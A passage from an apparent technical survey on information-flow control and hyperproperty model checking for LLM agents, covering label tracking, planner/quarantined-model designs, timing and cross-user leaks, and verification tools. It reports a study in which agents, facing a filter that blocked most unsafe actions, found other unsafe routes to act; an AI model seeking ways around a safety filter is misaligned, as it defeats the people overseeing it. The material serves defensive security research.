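However, the decision to send a message can also carry information. Suppose an agent reads Alice's private bit and sends Bob a fixed greeting only if the bit is on. The greeting contains nothing secret, but its arrival reveals the bit. *The LLMbda Calculus* points out that FIDES's confidentiality guarantee does not cover such leaks. The paper's own system also labels the choice of what to do next, so the greeting would carry Alice's label. That system's guarantee is still "termination-insensitive", meaning it does not cover what Bob could learn from whether the program finishes.

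### The cost to usefulness

Labels are easy to track through ordinary code, where the result of an addition depends only on the numbers added. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), nobody yet knows how to track them precisely through a language model, so the output has to carry the labels of every input, as if all of them had influenced it. After a few steps, all the data may carry every label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that cautious restrictions can then stop an agent from doing legitimate work, such as following instructions in external documentation.

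Researchers have several ways to keep labels narrower:

- Two models can share the work. The planning model handles untrusted data only as named variables, and a second, quarantined model reads the contents. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) credits the pattern to Simon Willison and lists FIDES and a similar system, CaMeL, as implementations.
- The original pattern forbids the quarantined model from using tools. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets it use them and relies on its labels to block unsafe calls.
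- The program can work out which messages influenced a reply and have the model write it again from those alone. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes earlier work in which such replies were about as useful as the originals and could carry fewer restrictions.
- A person can approve exceptions, at the price of some of the agent's autonomy.

The loss of usefulness from information-flow control also depends on how a system divides its work. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) varied the number of agents, the connections between them and the tools each one could use. Some features of the network had a rank correlation of up to 0.96 with the loss of usefulness. The loss was smaller in denser networks, and giving sensitive tools only to particular agents could also reduce it. A rank correlation helps a designer choose between arrangements,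 but it doesn't predict how many tasks an agent will fail.

Even when a filter blocks most unsafe actions, agents may complete few tasks safely. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of agent safety. In one of them, a filter blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The study tested a filter that judged single actions, not information-flow control, and Dantas and colleagues call for independent replication. But an agent restricted by information-flow labels can also look for ways around a refusal, so the share of tasks completed safely is a better measure than the number of blocked calls.

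### Leaks that labels miss

Labels follow data through the program, but a secret can also reach Bob by other routes, such as timing. In the prompt-caching leak that Gu and colleagues found, the response time would carry information even if every label on a reply were correct. A provider can close this leak by giving each user a separate cache, but loses some of the savings from sharing.

Data can also leak between users through the infrastructure an assistant runs on. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* assumes, like earlier work on such agents, that the user, the planning model and the tools' code are trustworthy. The 2023 ChatGPT bug that showed people titles from other users' chats violated an assumption of this sort. If a storage system returns Alice's data in answer to Bob's request, the program may label it as Bob's. The attack that made a server greet Bob as Alice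 also targeted the server rather than the assistant's own program.

Leaks through training data are even harder to check. If a provider trains a model on Alice's messages, the model may repeat them to Bob in a conversation where nothing carries her label. Comparing two conversations with the same model can't detect this, because her data is in the weights both times. The check would have to treat training as part of the run and compare a model trained on her messages with one trained without them. Differential privacy is based on a probabilistic version of this comparison and limits how much one person's data can change the likelihood of any result.

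### Model checkers for hyperproperties

The program around a language model is often simple enough to describe as a finite transition system. We can then treat the model as a component that may choose any reply. *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* treats the editor in its conference example similarly. The observer is a reviewer who should learn nothing about articles assigned to others. Generalised non-interference holds if the editor may choose freely among the recommendations for an article, but correctly fails if the editor may also draw on reviews of other articles, because this leaks information. A language model could take the editor's place.

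That work introduces a tool called HyperPardinus and compares it with earlier model checkers, which Finkbeiner also surveys:

| Tool | Requirements it accepts | Method | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCHyper | HyperLTL | Puts copies of a circuit side by side | Users must help it find runs for ∃ |
| HyperQB | HyperLTL | Explores a fixed number of steps with a logic solver | Some checks are inconclusive |
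| AutoHyper | HyperQPTL | Compares automata | Lists the system's states one by one |
| HyperPardinus | HyperLTL with first-order logic | Translates high-level models for other checkers | Users must limit the number of objects |

In the conference example, that limit was three reviewers and three articles, so the results don't cover larger conferences.

All these tools advance the traces in step, which can cause false alarms. *Verifying Asynchronous Hyperproperties in Reactive Systems* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2025) gives the example of a program that outputs the same sequence whatever the secret is, but takes one extra step on some runs. An observer who can't measure time learns nothing about the secret, yet the synchronous formula for observational determinism is false. The paper's prototype accepts formulas that let a trace pause, and treats checking as a game in which one player tries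 to line up the traces and the other tries to stop it. If the first player can always win, the system satisfies the formula. The method can't settle every case, because the general problem is undecidable.

Synchronous TeamLTL would give the same false alarm and, as far as published work shows, has no model checker of its own. The tools in the table and Beutner and Finkbeiner's prototype all take formulas with named traces.

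### Compiling team formulas for existing tools

TeamLTL may not need a model checker of its own, because several of its fragments translate into logics that existing tools accept. A compiler could choose the tool according to the formula:

- dep(q; y) and the robustness atom compare two runs of one step each, so they fit the format of Boetius and Leue and could go to a neural-network verifier.
- The non-interference formula is 2-coherent, so it translates into HyperLTL, and MCHyper could check it.
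- F p is left-flat, so it translates into HyperQPTL, which AutoHyper accepts.

The main argument for such a compiler is that short formulas are easier to get right. For example, the formula for an assistant with two hidden modes has two dependence atoms, while its HyperQPTL version needs eight extra propositions. Mistakes in specifications are a problem in practice. Dantas and colleagues report a benchmark on which only 25% to 34% of language models' translations from English into a planning language had the right meaning. The benchmark didn't involve team logic, so it is evidence that readable specifications are needed, but not that TeamLTL would provide them. A second advantage is that the same team formula could apply to a log, a finite model of the program and, for one-step requirements, the network itself.

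Verifiers and testers for learned systems almost always compare two runs, or some other fixed number. HyperLTL can express all of these requirements, and its formula for non-interference is about as short as the team version. HyperLTL also names the runs, which helps when a check fails because the counterexample is a pair of runs already labelled π and π′ in the formula. Team formulas are easy to get wrong, for example through a careless split or a missing quantifier A, and translation can make them exponentially longer. The compiler doesn't help with group fairness, which depends on frequencies and therefore needs statistical tools.

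For classifiers, the second case is stronger. Their runs last one step, so a shared moment in time, the main thing that TeamLTL can express and HyperLTL can't, plays no part. Agents run for many steps, and there a shared moment could matter. Suppose an operator wants to replace the access key to Alice's calendar at a fixed step, without interrupting any task that is using it. If h means "the agent is using the calendar", the operator needs a step at which h is false on every possible run:

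F ¬h

HyperLTL can't express this, because an agent may stop using the calendar and start again later. AutoHyper could check the translated formula on a finite model of the agent's program. A much simpler program could also check it by tracking the set of possible states, as the algorithm for formulas without splitjunctions does. The formula could be written in TeamLTL, but the operator would hardly need a compiler for it.
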